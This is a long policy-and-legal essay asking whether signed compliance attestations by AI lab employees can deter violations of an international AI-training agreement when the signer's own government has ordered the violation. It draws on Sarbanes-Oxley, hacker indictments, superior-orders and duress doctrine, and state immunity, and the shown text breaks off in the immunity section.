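# Whether personal attestations deter violations directed by a state

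## What a personal attestation is and what a state's order does to it

A personal attestation is a signed statement by a named individual that an organisation complies with stated rules. The individual faces a penalty if they know the statement is false. US law already requires such statements about company accounts. Some researchers who study international agreements on artificial intelligence want employees of AI developers to make similar statements, certifying at regular intervals that their employer has done none of the work an agreement forbids. A firm can pay a fine and continue operating, but someone signing a lie knows they could go to prison for it.

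That is a reasonable deterrent when the firm is the one cheating. Its effect is much less clear when the government is behind the violation. A government can join an agreement that limits AI development and then secretly order one of its own labs to break the limit. The person who gives the attestation (the signer) must then either lie to foreign governments or defy the government at home, which controls the prosecutors who could most easily charge the signer. The question is whether a possible penalty from abroad, or from a later government at home, can still influence the signer's choice, and what the signature is worth to other states if nothing can.

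### The parts that make it work at home

The usual model for personal attestations is the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under sections 302 and 906, chief executives and chief financial officers must personally certify their company's financial reports each quarter, and they face criminal penalties for false statements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses these sections as the precedent for attestations about AI.

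An arrangement of this kind needs four things. The first is a named signer, so that blame can't be shifted to the organisation as a whole. The second is that the signer has personal knowledge, or at least a job that makes ignorance hard to believe, because a lawyer who signs whatever the engineers send up can be wrong without lying. The third is an offence of making a knowingly false statement, separate from whatever the firm did, so that a court can convict by finding only that the statement was false and the signer knew it. The fourth is a prosecutor willing to bring the charge.

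The deterrent effect of a personal attestation depends on the prosecutor being separate from the fraud. This is easy to overlook because in company law the separation usually exists already. An American prosecutor who charges a finance chief over false accounts normally has no stake in the accounts. Nobody in the prosecutor's office told the finance chief to falsify them, and a trial embarrasses the company, not the government.

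### The proposal for AI

Scher starts from a draft international agreement that would halt the premature development of superintelligent AI, partly by controlling chips and partly by forbidding certain research. The paper lists 28 ways governments might check that nobody is doing the forbidden research. One is "multi-party compliance attestations". Organisations at high risk of doing such research, including current developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would periodically submit statements from several independent employees that no forbidden research is active or planned. Scher suggests five or more signers from different divisions.

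The measure would be cheap and quick to set up, though Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary. The catalogue lists it among the measures for organisations the inspectors already know about. For covert projects, the paper relies on other tools, mainly whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

Scher doesn't explain why there should be five signers when Sarbanes-Oxley has only two, but simple arithmetic suggests a reason. Suppose each signer independently has a one-in-five chance, an invented figure, of refusing to sign a false statement. The chance that at least one of five refuses is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, compared with 20% for a single signer. Choosing signers from different divisions makes the assumption of independence safer, since people who share a boss and a workplace tend to make the same excuses. It also makes it more likely that at least one signer would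 have noticed the hidden work.

The draft agreement requires each party to prohibit and prevent the forbidden research but, as Scher notes, doesn't specify enforcement in any detail. Penalties could plausibly include prison. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level once the research became a crime, but calls the figure speculative and says it is sensitive to how credible the enforcement is. Under this scheme, each government enforces the ban and punishes its own people.

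### Where things stand in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no international agreement in force limits AI training, so there is no such agreement for anyone to attest to. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explained. In October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. In September the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; "super intelligence"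 is the Trump administration's name for AI. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reported that the two sides plan to exchange practices for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). During the visit Trump also rejected global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December.

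The White House Accord on Super Intelligence carries the kind of signatures a personal attestation needs. Trump and six technology executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google, signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a commitment to four layers of controls and audits, with a page of signatures attached. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* points out that the accord names no penalty for a company that falls short.

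A penalty wouldn't turn the accord into an attestation, though, because the executives promised to do certain things in future and did not certify that anything had or hadn't happened. If Congress attached a prison term to the accord, a prosecutor could perhaps charge a broken promise, but would have no false report to show a jury. Signers also change jobs. Jensen Huang, who signed as head of Nvidia, had resigned by the time of the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and a former chief executive can't carry out a promise about Nvidia's internal controls. But a statement about last quarter stays true or false after the signer leaves, and the signer remains answerable for it.

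### Three kinds of violation

Suppose an agreement with personal attestations exists and a lab breaks it. The value of the attestations depends on what role the lab's own government played in the breach.

In the simplest case, a firm's executives hide a forbidden project from the ministry that supervises them and sign a false statement to cover it up. All four parts of the attestation work in this case. The government has promised other states that its labs comply, and the firm has embarrassed it by breaking that promise, so prosecutors have strong reason to charge the signer.

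Sometimes officials suspect a breach but don't investigate because they find it useful or awkward. This lowers the signer's risk of prosecution but doesn't remove it, because nobody has promised the signer anything. A newspaper story, a complaint from a treaty partner or a new minister could prompt prosecutors to act at any time. The government could then charge the signer while admitting to nothing worse than inattention, and it might even welcome having one person to blame.

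A state-directed violation is a breach that the government itself ordered. Such an order can leave three of the attestation's four parts in place. The signer is still named and, if anything, knows more than before, since the order removes all doubt about what the lab is doing. The offence can stay on the statute book unchanged. The fourth part, the prosecutor, is gone, because the officials who could approve a charge want the project to stay secret, and a trial would risk putting the order itself into evidence.

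A personal attestation is supposed to make honesty the safe course for the signer, because lying carries a domestic penalty. A state's order to commit the violation removes that penalty and makes honesty dangerous. A government that has ordered a secret project has little reason to punish a signer who lies about it and strong reasons to punish one who refuses to sign or tells a foreign inspector the truth.

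Extra signers don't help much either. The case for five signers depended on each of them deciding independently, but a ministry can give all five the same order and the same warning. If whatever persuades one of them persuades the others, the 67% calculated earlier falls back to 20%, however many people sign.

This account is too pessimistic for some countries, because governments don't always act as one. A ministry may have hidden its order from parliament or the justice ministry, and some prosecutors are independent enough to charge an official's accomplice. In such cases some of the domestic risk remains, and the minister who gave the order shares it. The hard case, which is the one worth testing, is when everybody who could authorise a charge either knows about the order or can't defy those who gave it.

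That case is central to the work on verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes heavy government involvement in future AI projects and treats sophisticated, well-resourced states as the main threat to an agreement. Scher's later paper sorts possible violators into covert state projects, established developers that generally obey the law, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. This is close to the division used here, but it classifies violators by who does the forbidden work. An ordered breach can fit both of the first two categories, because a ministry in a hurry would turn to an established lab with a good record and law-abiding staff.

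Scher suggests that world leaders declare publicly that taking part in a secret AI project is a serious offence, even on a superior's instructions. The precedent is a 1973 directive in which James Schlesinger, then head of the CIA, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A leader's declaration might strengthen a reluctant employee's resolve. But a leader who means to cheat can make it as easily as an honest one, and Scher does not count it as verification in the usual sense.

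### The technical chief and the ministry

The example used throughout is an invented country that has joined an agreement banning undeclared training runs above a certain size. (A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and its size is the total amount of computing it uses.) Scher and Thiergart examine a rule much like this one. Inspectors would first locate the country's AI chips and set aside sites too small to matter. They would then check operators' records of chip use at the remaining sites until the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart say the weak spot is that several modest clusters, for example of 5,000 chips each, might together carry out a large run.

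An attestation is meant to cover what such records miss. In this country the technical chief of the leading lab must sign one every quarter, certifying that the lab took part in no undeclared training run above the threshold in the previous three months. She is a good choice of signer because she assigns the engineers and approves the computing budget, so a run of that size could hardly happen without her.

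This quarter a ministry has ordered a violation. The signer's engineers are carrying it out with the lab's code, at sites that are not on any inspector's list. The ministry has told her to sign the attestation as usual.

If she signs the false attestation, she faces no threat at home, and governments abroad receive a form identical to last quarter's, which was true. If she refuses, the ministry will know by the end of the day. Whether she could safely refuse or leave the country depends on matters outside the attestation, such as asylum.

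### Four threats from outside

If she is to run any risk by signing, it has to come from somewhere the ministry doesn't control. There are four candidates.

- **Foreign indictment.** Prosecutors in another country, the forum state, charge her with a crime over the false statement or the breach it concealed. They can put her on trial in person only if she travels there or some other government hands her over.
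- **Sanctions.** A foreign government names her on a sanctions list and freezes whatever assets she holds within its reach. This needs no arrest and no trial.
- **Travel bans.** Foreign governments refuse her entry. The same listing often does both jobs, but a ban can hurt someone who keeps no money abroad, particularly a scientist whose colleagues and conferences are in other countries.
- **Deferred liability.** The government that gave the order loses power, and prosecutors under its successor open the files and charge her at home.

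Deferred liability would let a domestic prosecutor bring a case, but only later, and perhaps never. An indictment abroad relies on a foreign prosecutor instead. Sanctions and travel bans need no prosecutor, but the penalty is milder.

No government has yet used any of these against someone who signed a false statement about compliance with an international limit on AI training, since no such limit exists. The evidence has to come by analogy from people in comparable positions, chiefly hackers who worked for states and scientists who built weapons for them. The technical chief may be easier to prosecute than a hacker, because investigators have to work out which person carried out a state's hack. In her case, foreign prosecutors would already have a false statement with her name and the date on it, though they would still have to prove that the run took place and that she knew about it.

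## Three views of what a signature is worth against a state

Among the writers whose arguments bear on this question, only Scher was writing about AI. The others wrote about hackers who work for governments or people who build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so their arguments apply to an AI lab only by analogy. They disagree about what a threat from abroad can do to someone whose own government protects them, and some of them think deterrence is the wrong question.

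### The signature can't deter a state

Scher says in one sentence that attestations are cheap but "would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary", without explaining why or exactly who the adversary is. The paper describes two kinds of violator as highly competent, secret state projects at security and established developers at building AI. The claim makes more sense for the state projects, since a criminal penalty ought to frighten the staff of a law-abiding developer.

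Writers on other kinds of state wrongdoing supply most of the missing argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. A person whose government tells her to sign a false statement will sign it if refusing would cost her more than lying.
2. Lying costs her nothing at home, because the government that ordered the violation controls the prosecutors.
3. Refusing could cost her a great deal, because the same government controls her career and can make life hard for her family.
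4. Foreign prosecutors are unlikely to get her into a courtroom, because her government won't hand her over and she can choose not to travel.
5. So she signs, and the order costs the government nothing.

Even people who reject the conclusion accept the second premise. Meselson (1997), in *Strengthening the BWC and Criminalizing Biological Weapons under International Law*, wanted officials to face trial abroad because domestic law "clearly does nothing to deter or punish" a biological weapons programme ordered by the state. (The BWC is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.) On the third premise, Scher suggests offering asylum to a whistleblower's family as well as to the whistleblower, which makes sense only if the family would otherwise be in danger.

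The fourth premise comes from critics of American hacking cases. Since 2014, US prosecutors have publicly indicted hackers who work for foreign governments, most of whom they cannot arrest. Goldsmith and Williams (2018) made the best-known case against this practice in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*. A later Brookings article, *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers*, said that one group of defendants "almost certainly will never appear in a U.S. court". C4ISRNET's *Is the US legal system an effective cyber deterrent?* (October 2018) reported that many experts outside government think the hackers won't feel any pressure to stop because they are so unlikely to be arrested.

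This argument holds even if there is some foreign penalty, as long as it looks small beside what the ministry can do. The ministry can also act sooner. It can dismiss the technical chief on the afternoon she refuses, while a foreign court can sentence her only after somebody discovers the hidden run, a prosecutor charges her, and she enters a country willing to arrest her. She might reasonably guess that one of these will never happen.

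Scher's verdict may also apply to more than deterrence. The paper defines verification broadly as anything that makes one party justifiably more confident that another is following the rules. A measure that is ineffective in that sense also fails to inform anyone. Scher still ranks attestations sixth of the twelve measures for declared organisations, in an informal order of priority that weighs cost against benefit. That seems about right for a measure that costs little and works only on ordinary violators.

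### Liability abroad can put the risk back

American prosecutors have heard the objection about arrests many times. Adam Hickey of the US Justice Department, in *Remarks at CyberNext DC* (2018), raised it himself. His answer was partly that consequences deter people by raising the costs of what they do, including costs to their reputation and finances, and that prison is only one such consequence. Officials who think this way, and the arms-control scholars who want weapons-makers to face trial abroad, can be read as making one argument:

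1. Governments act through individuals, and each of them decides whether to take part.
2. Those individuals want things that their own government can't guarantee, such as foreign travel, savings abroad, and work with foreign companies or universities.
3. Other governments can take these away without arresting anyone, and can arrest anyone who travels to the wrong place.
4. Some people value these things enough to refuse the work, or to stay out of jobs where they might be told to do it.
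5. So liability abroad can replace some of the deterrence that the state's order removed.

The arms-control case rests on the first premise. *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons under International Criminal Law* (Meselson and Robinson, 2004) begins from the observation that every weapons programme results from the decisions of individual officials, suppliers or scientists. Meselson's earlier paper adds a moral reason for charging the people responsible. When other countries catch a state cheating, such charges let them avoid what may otherwise be a choice between doing nothing and imposing sanctions that harm or kill innocent people.

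On the second and third premises, the prosecutors talk mostly about travel. Scott Brady, then the US attorney in western Pennsylvania, told reporters that charges have deterrent value even when the defendants are out of reach, because they know that any country with an extradition treaty may send them to the United States. Hickey said that nine Iranians charged with hacking universities almost certainly could not leave Iran without being arrested. US officials made a similar case for sanctions on Iranian weapons researchers in a briefing reproduced in Iran Watch's *Senior Administration Officials on Iran*. They expected sanctions to keep the researchers from conferences and posts at foreign universities, and they aimed the warning at young professionals in particular. Steven Mnuchin, then the US Treasury Secretary, warned of "professional, personal and financial isolation", as quoted in The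 Algemeiner's *US Enacts ‘Radioactive’ Sanctions Against Iran’s Nuclear and Missile Programs* (2019).

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which its defenders state cautiously. Sean Kanuck, a former US national intelligence officer for cyber issues, asked whether being named might damage a hacker's career, livelihood and family benefits, and whether this might discourage other talented people from taking the same path. His answer was "Who knows?", according to C4ISRNET.

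Part of Kanuck's reasoning doesn't carry over to attestations. Naming a hacker makes him harder for the government to use again, but the technical chief never had any cover to lose, since her name has been on the form from the start. The part about private prospects fits her better. Nextgov's *Why pay attention to indictments of foreign hackers?* (2020) distinguished military officers, whom the possibility of indictment very rarely deters, from contractors who hack for a government on the side and have other business interests to protect. The technical chief of a lab with foreign customers and co-authors is more like the contractor, though she would be more like the officer if the ministry moved her into a closed military programme with a state salary and no foreign contacts.

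The arms-control scholars wanted something stronger than one country's charges. The Harvard Sussex Program's *International Criminalization of Biological and Chemical Weapons* (1996) proposed a treaty under which someone who made such weapons in one country would risk trial or extradition in any member country they later visited. This would make travel risky in many more countries, both for the people who made the weapons and for those who gave the orders. James Crawford, a Cambridge law professor who helped draft the text, told Times Higher Education that it was meant to deter terrorists "or indeed government officials". Meselson thought that anyone contemplating biological weapons, up to a head of state, "might well reconsider" if they faced indictment. An attestation alone covers fewer people, because the minister who orders the run doesn't sign anything.

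### The signature is worth having for what it reveals

Some of the people who have studied the hacking charges most closely think the argument about deterrence has crowded out better reasons for bringing them. In *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?*, Maurer and Hinck (2019) list six purposes that charges can serve: putting pressure on foreign governments, publicly identifying who carried out an attack, disrupting hacker networks, supporting other measures such as sanctions, giving victims some redress, and building international norms. They write that dismissing the charges because they haven't improved deterrence means rejecting them "for the wrong reason". Hinck and Maurer (2020) develop the idea in a full journal article, *Persistent Enforcement*.

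The law professor Chimène Keitner reaches a similar conclusion in *Attribution by Indictment* (2019), which gives charges three functions: coercing offenders, deterring them, and expressing a standard of behaviour. She observes that the four governments behind the hacking, China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, don't respond much to public shaming. The most important audience may therefore be America's allies and the public, who can come to agree on what happened and on what states shouldn't do.

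Carried over to attestations, the case goes like this:

1. Other governments need to find out about a violation and then convince their allies that it happened.
2. An attestation is a definite claim about a fixed period with a person's name under it, so evidence can contradict it more squarely than it can a ministry's general assurances.
3. If evidence does contradict it, other governments can accuse the ordering state of a specific lie and use that to justify sanctions or demand an inspection.
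4. If the statements stop, or an established signer suddenly disappears from them, outsiders have a reason to look harder. A warrant canary is meant to work this way: a company regularly states that it has received no secret government order, and readers draw their own conclusions if the statement vanishes.
5. Attestations cost little, so they are worth collecting even if they never deter a single signer.

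The fifth premise borrows half of Scher's sentence, the half about cost, while the rest of the argument disputes the other half.

The analogy with indictments is loose here because an attestation comes from the accused side, before anyone has investigated. Investigators in the accusing country write an indictment after gathering evidence, and a US grand jury or judge must find probable cause before the charge can go ahead. Maurer and Hinck think that test is a large part of what makes the charges believable to outsiders. An attestation by itself proves nothing about the hidden run. Most of what Maurer, Hinck and Keitner value would come later, when a foreign prosecutor charges the technical chief and lays out the evidence that she lied. The attestation helps by giving that prosecutor a clear falsehood to charge.

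Maurer and Hinck point out that a public charge can also expose the intelligence sources behind it. A government that learned of the hidden run from an informant inside the lab might prefer to keep the informant and say nothing, and then its allies would learn nothing from the false signature.

Hickey partly holds this view too. After defending the charges as a deterrent, he said that even where nobody had been arrested, they had "served a greater purpose", such as supporting sanctions, trade measures and joint diplomacy. So a person can hold both the second and third views. The first view is compatible with the third only if the state can't make its false statements look exactly like true ones.

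### Deterring the signer and deterring the government

A threat deters the signer if she refuses to sign, and it deters the government if ministers abandon the project or never order it. Either can happen without the other. The technical chief might refuse, and the ministry might replace her within days. Or she might be willing to sign anything, while the ministry holds back because it fears how its allies would respond if they discovered the lie.

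The two are connected, though, because a government that can't find anyone willing to sign has a problem. Its seriousness depends on how many signatures the agreement requires and how many people may give them. Suppose ten people at the lab are eligible and the threat of foreign punishment gives each an 80% chance of refusing (again an invented figure). If one signature is enough, the chance that at least one of them will sign is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so the threat hardly constrains the state even though it deters most of the individuals. If the agreement requires five signatures, the chance of getting them falls to about 3%. If the state can then widen the pool to fifty people, that chance rises to about 98%. As before, these figures hold only if people decide independently.

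Maurer and Hinck similarly expect charges against hackers to do more to discourage individuals from working for a hostile government than to change that government's policy. Even so, a state that has to plan around the exposure or arrest of its hackers faces some extra burden, which they describe as partial deterrence.

An honest signer is easier to replace than a skilled hacker, however, because signing a form takes no skill and the government needs only someone who qualifies under the rules. Liability would deter more if it also covered the engineers who carry out the forbidden run, as the Harvard Sussex proposal would have covered anyone who knowingly took part in making the weapons. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands, so a government might struggle to replace many who refused. But Scher also expects AI systems to take over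 much of the research, perhaps all of it, which could leave few engineers for a foreign prosecutor to frighten, though the agreement could still require human signers.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. **Can the law reach the signer?** The second view needs a foreign court that has the power to try her and won't excuse her because she acted for her state. Sanctions and travel bans could survive a "no" here, since they don't depend on a trial.
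2. **Have such threats changed anyone's behaviour?** The officials who defend charges and sanctions describe how people ought to respond. The record of hackers and weapons scientists can show whether they did.
3. **Do the threats outweigh the cost of refusing?** Keitner asks whether a hacker's fear of punishment is large enough compared with the money and other rewards on offer. The technical chief also has to compare it with what her government might do to her if she says no.
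4. **Can the state avoid honest signers?** If it can choose who signs or keep signers ignorant of the hidden run, frightening individuals won't restrain it.
5. **Do lapses or lies inform outsiders?** The third view depends on this one. Foreign governments would have to notice a missing statement or expose a false one, and learn something from it that they didn't already know.

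## Whether the state's order excuses the signer

Suppose the technical chief signs, the hidden run is discovered a year later, and police arrest her while she is changing planes in a forum state. Functional immunity, which protects people who act officially for a state, might bar the forum state's courts from trying her. If they can try her, her lawyers will want to argue that the ministry's order excuses what she did.

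A defendant who argues that the ministry ordered her to lie admits that the run took place and that she knew about it, which is much of what prosecutors would otherwise have to prove. She also implicates her government, which may still be able to retaliate against her family. This defense makes sense only if it is likely to acquit her or shorten her sentence.

### Superior orders

The modern rule on orders dates from the 1945 Nuremberg Charter, which set up the tribunal that tried the Nazi leaders. Under Article 8, a defendant who had obeyed his government or a superior was still responsible, though the judges could reduce his punishment if justice required it. In 1950 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, restated the rule as Principle IV of the Nuremberg Principles and added the condition that "a moral choice was in fact possible" to the person who obeyed.

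The moral-choice test depends less on the order itself than on what would have happened to someone who disobeyed it. If the ministry simply told the technical chief to sign, she had a moral choice, however senior the official. She probably had no such choice if an officer held a gun to her head.

The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, adopted in 1998, is more lenient. Under Article 33, an order excuses the accused if three conditions all hold:

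1. The accused had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior who gave the order.
2. The accused did not know that the order was unlawful.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always fail the third condition.

The technical chief might meet the first condition if a defence or secrecy law obliges her lab to follow the ministry's instructions. The third is arguable, because an order to leave a secret project off a form might pass for ordinary government secrecy, whereas an order to shoot prisoners is obviously criminal. She would probably fail the second, because a sensible attestation form would state the penalty for lying just above the signature, and she has signed one every quarter. She could say that the ministry's lawyers assured her a secret exemption made the omission legal. A court might believe that from a junior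 employee, but it would be less likely to believe it from the head of the technical staff, who knew that the form existed to inform other governments and that they had agreed to no such exemption.

A court could apply these rules to the signer only by analogy, because diplomats wrote them for atrocities and aggressive war. Article 33 covers crimes within the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction, and a false compliance statement isn't one of them. German courts convicted East German border guards after reunification despite their orders, but those guards had killed people. Unless an AI agreement contains its own rule about orders, the forum state's ordinary criminal law would determine whether the order excuses her. Judges there might well refuse to let another state's ministry authorise a crime against their own law, but her lawyers could argue otherwise, and courts in two forum states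 could disagree.

### Duress

Duress excuses people because of a threat, whoever made it, but in practice the threat often comes with an order. Li (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Li*, treated duress as obedience to a superior's order under threat of death.

Li was one of five appeal judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) who heard the case of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who took part in a massacre of prisoners in Bosnia in 1995. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*, Erdemović recalled killing about 70 people. He said he had acted under threats to his life. IWPR, a news organisation that followed the trial, reported that on appeal his lawyers cited the law of about ten civil-law countries to show that duress could be a complete defence, while the prosecutor took his examples only from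 common-law countries.

In the *Erdemović Case* (ICTY, 1997), the judges ruled against Erdemović by three votes to two, holding that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who has killed innocent people. The presiding judge, Antonio Cassese, dissented, citing courts that had accepted duress even in cases of unlawful killing (ICTY, 1997). The judges let Erdemović enter a new plea because he hadn't understood the first one. He pleaded guilty to a war crime, and in 1998 the tribunal cut his sentence from ten years to five, counting duress among the mitigating factors.

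The ruling concerns killing, so it leaves the technical chief free to plead duress. English courts similarly don't allow duress as a defence to murder, but they have allowed it for lying to a court. In *R v Hudson and Taylor* (1971), two young women had given false evidence after a gang threatened to cut them up, and one of the gang sat watching in the public gallery. The Court of Appeal quashed their perjury convictions, even though nobody could have attacked them in the courtroom. In *R v Hasan* (2005), the House of Lords criticised that generous view of how immediate a threat must be. Still, a false statement to an official body is much closer to a false attestation than what Erdemović did.

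Article 31(1)(d) of the Rome Statute sets out a fuller test. The accused must have faced a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to themselves or another person. They must have acted "necessarily and reasonably" to avoid it, and must not have intended to cause a greater harm than the one they were avoiding. The article does not exclude killing, but someone who shoots 70 people to save one life will have much more difficulty meeting the last condition than someone who signs a false form for the same reason.

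A prosecutor could reply that the harm comes from the training run, which governments banned because they thought it dangerous, and that the form helped to hide the run. That is a fair point about consequences, but the condition concerns the harm she intended. If she signed to keep her son alive, she presumably didn't intend an AI catastrophe.

The kind of threat matters more. If an officer tells her that someone will kill her son unless she signs tonight, she has a strong case under Article 31. Her case is weaker if he only remarks that accidents happen, because she would have to show that the danger was imminent. A threat of prison doesn't meet the article's wording unless she would also face serious bodily harm there, such as torture. Some national laws are broader. Section 35 of the German criminal code, for example, also covers a present danger to liberty, so she might do better in a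 German court. A ministry can also threaten prison without breaking its own law, since it can charge her with revealing state secrets if she refuses and explains why.

The threat of dismissal falls far short of excusing a false attestation, even though losing the job could end the signer's career. If it were an excuse, any employer could excuse its signers by threatening to fire them.

The signer's position gets worse each time she signs. A court might accept that she had no time to think when she signed in the first quarter, but by the fourth it will ask why she told nobody, particularly if she had been abroad in the meantime. Any signer arrested at a foreign airport has left the country at least once. She can answer that her family stayed behind and the threat to them never stopped, and the words "another person" cover that sort of case.

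She also has to show that the threat was real. In the 1950s and 1960s, some German defendants avoided conviction for wartime crimes by claiming that refusing would have endangered their lives. Later research found that German soldiers and SS men who refused criminal orders had not faced drastic consequences. A court trying the technical chief would want to know what happened to others who refused to sign, and most of the evidence would be in the ordering state's files.

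### Foreign sovereign compulsion

American law excuses companies more readily. Under the doctrine of foreign sovereign compulsion, which courts have applied mainly in antitrust cases, a firm may escape liability for something a foreign government required it to do, even if nobody's life was threatened.

In the leading case, Interamerican Refining planned to process cheap Venezuelan crude oil at a refinery in New Jersey and sell the products abroad. Venezuelan officials disliked the low prices and one of the owners, who had belonged to a rival political faction. In March 1960 they summoned two oil producers and told them not to let any more Venezuelan oil reach Interamerican. The refinery soon closed, and its owners sued the suppliers for an illegal boycott.

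Judge Caleb Wright dismissed the suit in *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo, Inc* (Wright, 1970). He held that genuine compulsion by a foreign government is a complete defence to an antitrust claim, because a firm's acts then become "effectively acts of the sovereign". Much of his reasoning would help the technical chief. He accepted the executives' testimony that officials had given them oral orders. The penalty for disobedience was commercial, since the government could stop a producer exporting oil. Wright refused to consider Interamerican's argument that the orders were invalid under Venezuelan law because nobody had written them down and published them. But he noted that the suppliers hadn't procured the order, so a lab that had lobbied its government for the secret run would be in a worse position.

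A government can help its companies make this kind of argument, as China did in the vitamin C litigation. American buyers sued four Chinese exporters in 2005 for fixing prices. China's Ministry of Commerce told the court that Chinese law had required the exporters to coordinate their prices. A jury nevertheless found the two remaining defendants liable, and the trial court awarded about $148 million. An appeal court threw out the award in 2016 because it considered itself bound by the ministry's reasonable account of Chinese law. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2018. According to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*, the justices held that American courts owe a foreign government's account of its own law respectful consideration but don't have to treat it as conclusive.

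The exporters still won in the second ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, *Animal Sci. Prods. v. Hebei Welcome Pharma. Co. Ltd* (2021). The majority read the regulations for itself and concluded that Chinese law did require price-fixing. It dismissed the case on grounds of international comity, the respect that courts give to other countries' laws, without deciding whether foreign sovereign compulsion applied. Compulsion requires a significant risk of substantial penalties for disobedience, and some courts also expect the firm to have tried in good faith to comply with American law, for example by asking its own government to relax the rule. The majority's comity analysis instead began with whether a firm could obey both countries' laws as written, however mild the penalties, and then weighed other factors such as the effect on foreign relations. Judge Richard Wesley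 dissented because he thought the exporters could have obeyed both countries' laws by setting their own prices above the official minimum.

The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in October 2022, as SCOTUSblog recorded. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Petition Challenges Second Circuit’s Comity Abstention Doctrine* warned that the ruling shows foreign governments how to immunise their companies by requiring the conduct and then filing a brief saying so.

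A ministry that had ordered a secret training run would find it awkward to file such a brief, because it would be admitting that it had broken the agreement. While it could still deny the run, it would more likely keep quiet or accuse the technical chief of lying. Once the run became public, it might have little left to lose by supporting her. Its earlier denials would not necessarily ruin her case, either. China told the World Trade Organization in 2002 that it "gave up export administration" of vitamin C. The Second Circuit judges weren't sure that this contradicted the Chinese ministry's account, but they found it entirely plausible that China had exaggerated its compliance to the trade body, and they still ruled for the exporters.

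The technical chief couldn't count on the same result. Both cases were civil suits against companies, and the vitamin C majority gave some weight to the fact that the US Justice Department hadn't brought criminal charges, whereas a government would be prosecuting her. The majority also used comity to decide how far Congress had meant an antitrust statute to reach. That question would be much less open under a statute that expressly punished foreign signers for false attestations. A secret order might not create the conflict that comity requires. If her country's published law still bans the run and punishes false attestations, she could obey the written law of both countries by telling the truth. The usual comity test also considers whether a treaty addresses the issue. The judges in the vitamin C case set that factor aside as irrelevant, but it would count heavily against someone who had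 lied about complying with a treaty.

### A clause that rules out the defence of orders

Treaty drafters can settle much of this in advance. Article 2(3) of the United Nations Convention against Torture bars anyone from invoking an order from a superior officer or a public authority to justify torture. An AI agreement could include a similar clause for knowingly false attestations. The clause should cover domestic laws as well as orders, since the vitamin C exporters won by pointing to regulations. Each member state would also need to write the rule into its own criminal law so that its courts could apply it.

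Governments may hesitate to accept the clause because it would apply to their own scientists too. The Second Circuit majority thought the United States would be affronted if a Chinese court refused even to consider that American law had required an American exporter's conduct. Every member of an agreement with this clause would have to accept that treatment.

Another objection is moral: the ministers chose to break the agreement, but the clause helps to convict an employee who may have had no real choice. Wright worried that without a defence of compulsion, American firms under conflicting orders would have to choose which country to do business in. Leaving a country is much harder for an employee than leaving a market is for a company, particularly if she knows the country's secrets and has children at school there.

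The clause doesn't have to go that far, because an order and a threat are different excuses. The agreement could say that orders never justify a false attestation, that duress remains a defence when someone faces death or serious injury, and that judges may reduce the sentence for lesser threats. Erdemović's five-year sentence for his part in a massacre shows how much a threat can count in sentencing. A signer who lied to stay out of prison might reasonably receive a very short sentence or none.

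The threat of prison should not excuse her completely, even though that would be kinder, because a ministry could then protect every signer by attaching a prison term to the order. Even the narrow version lets a ruthless government protect signers by threatening to kill. Drafters should accept that gap, since closing it would mean convicting people who lied to save a life. The clause would still apply to a signer whose government offered her a promotion or warned only that she might lose her job.

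## Whether a foreign court may try someone who signed for a state

A foreign court can consider the signer's excuses only if it may try her. Under international law, functional immunity generally stops one country's criminal courts from trying another country's officials for their official acts, on the theory that such a trial would be a trial of the foreign state. The immunity belongs to the state, which can waive it, and it still covers officials' official acts after they leave office. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers also have a personal immunity that blocks foreign prosecution for anything they do, but they lose it when they leave office.

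On 15 May 2026 the International Law Commission adopted 17 draft articles on the subject, after almost twenty years of work. Judges who face an unfamiliar immunity claim may well consult them, although they are not a treaty and are not binding. Under the articles, the technical chief's case raises four questions: whether she is a state official, whether signing was an official act, whether an exception covers the offence, and whether her state has claimed or waived immunity.

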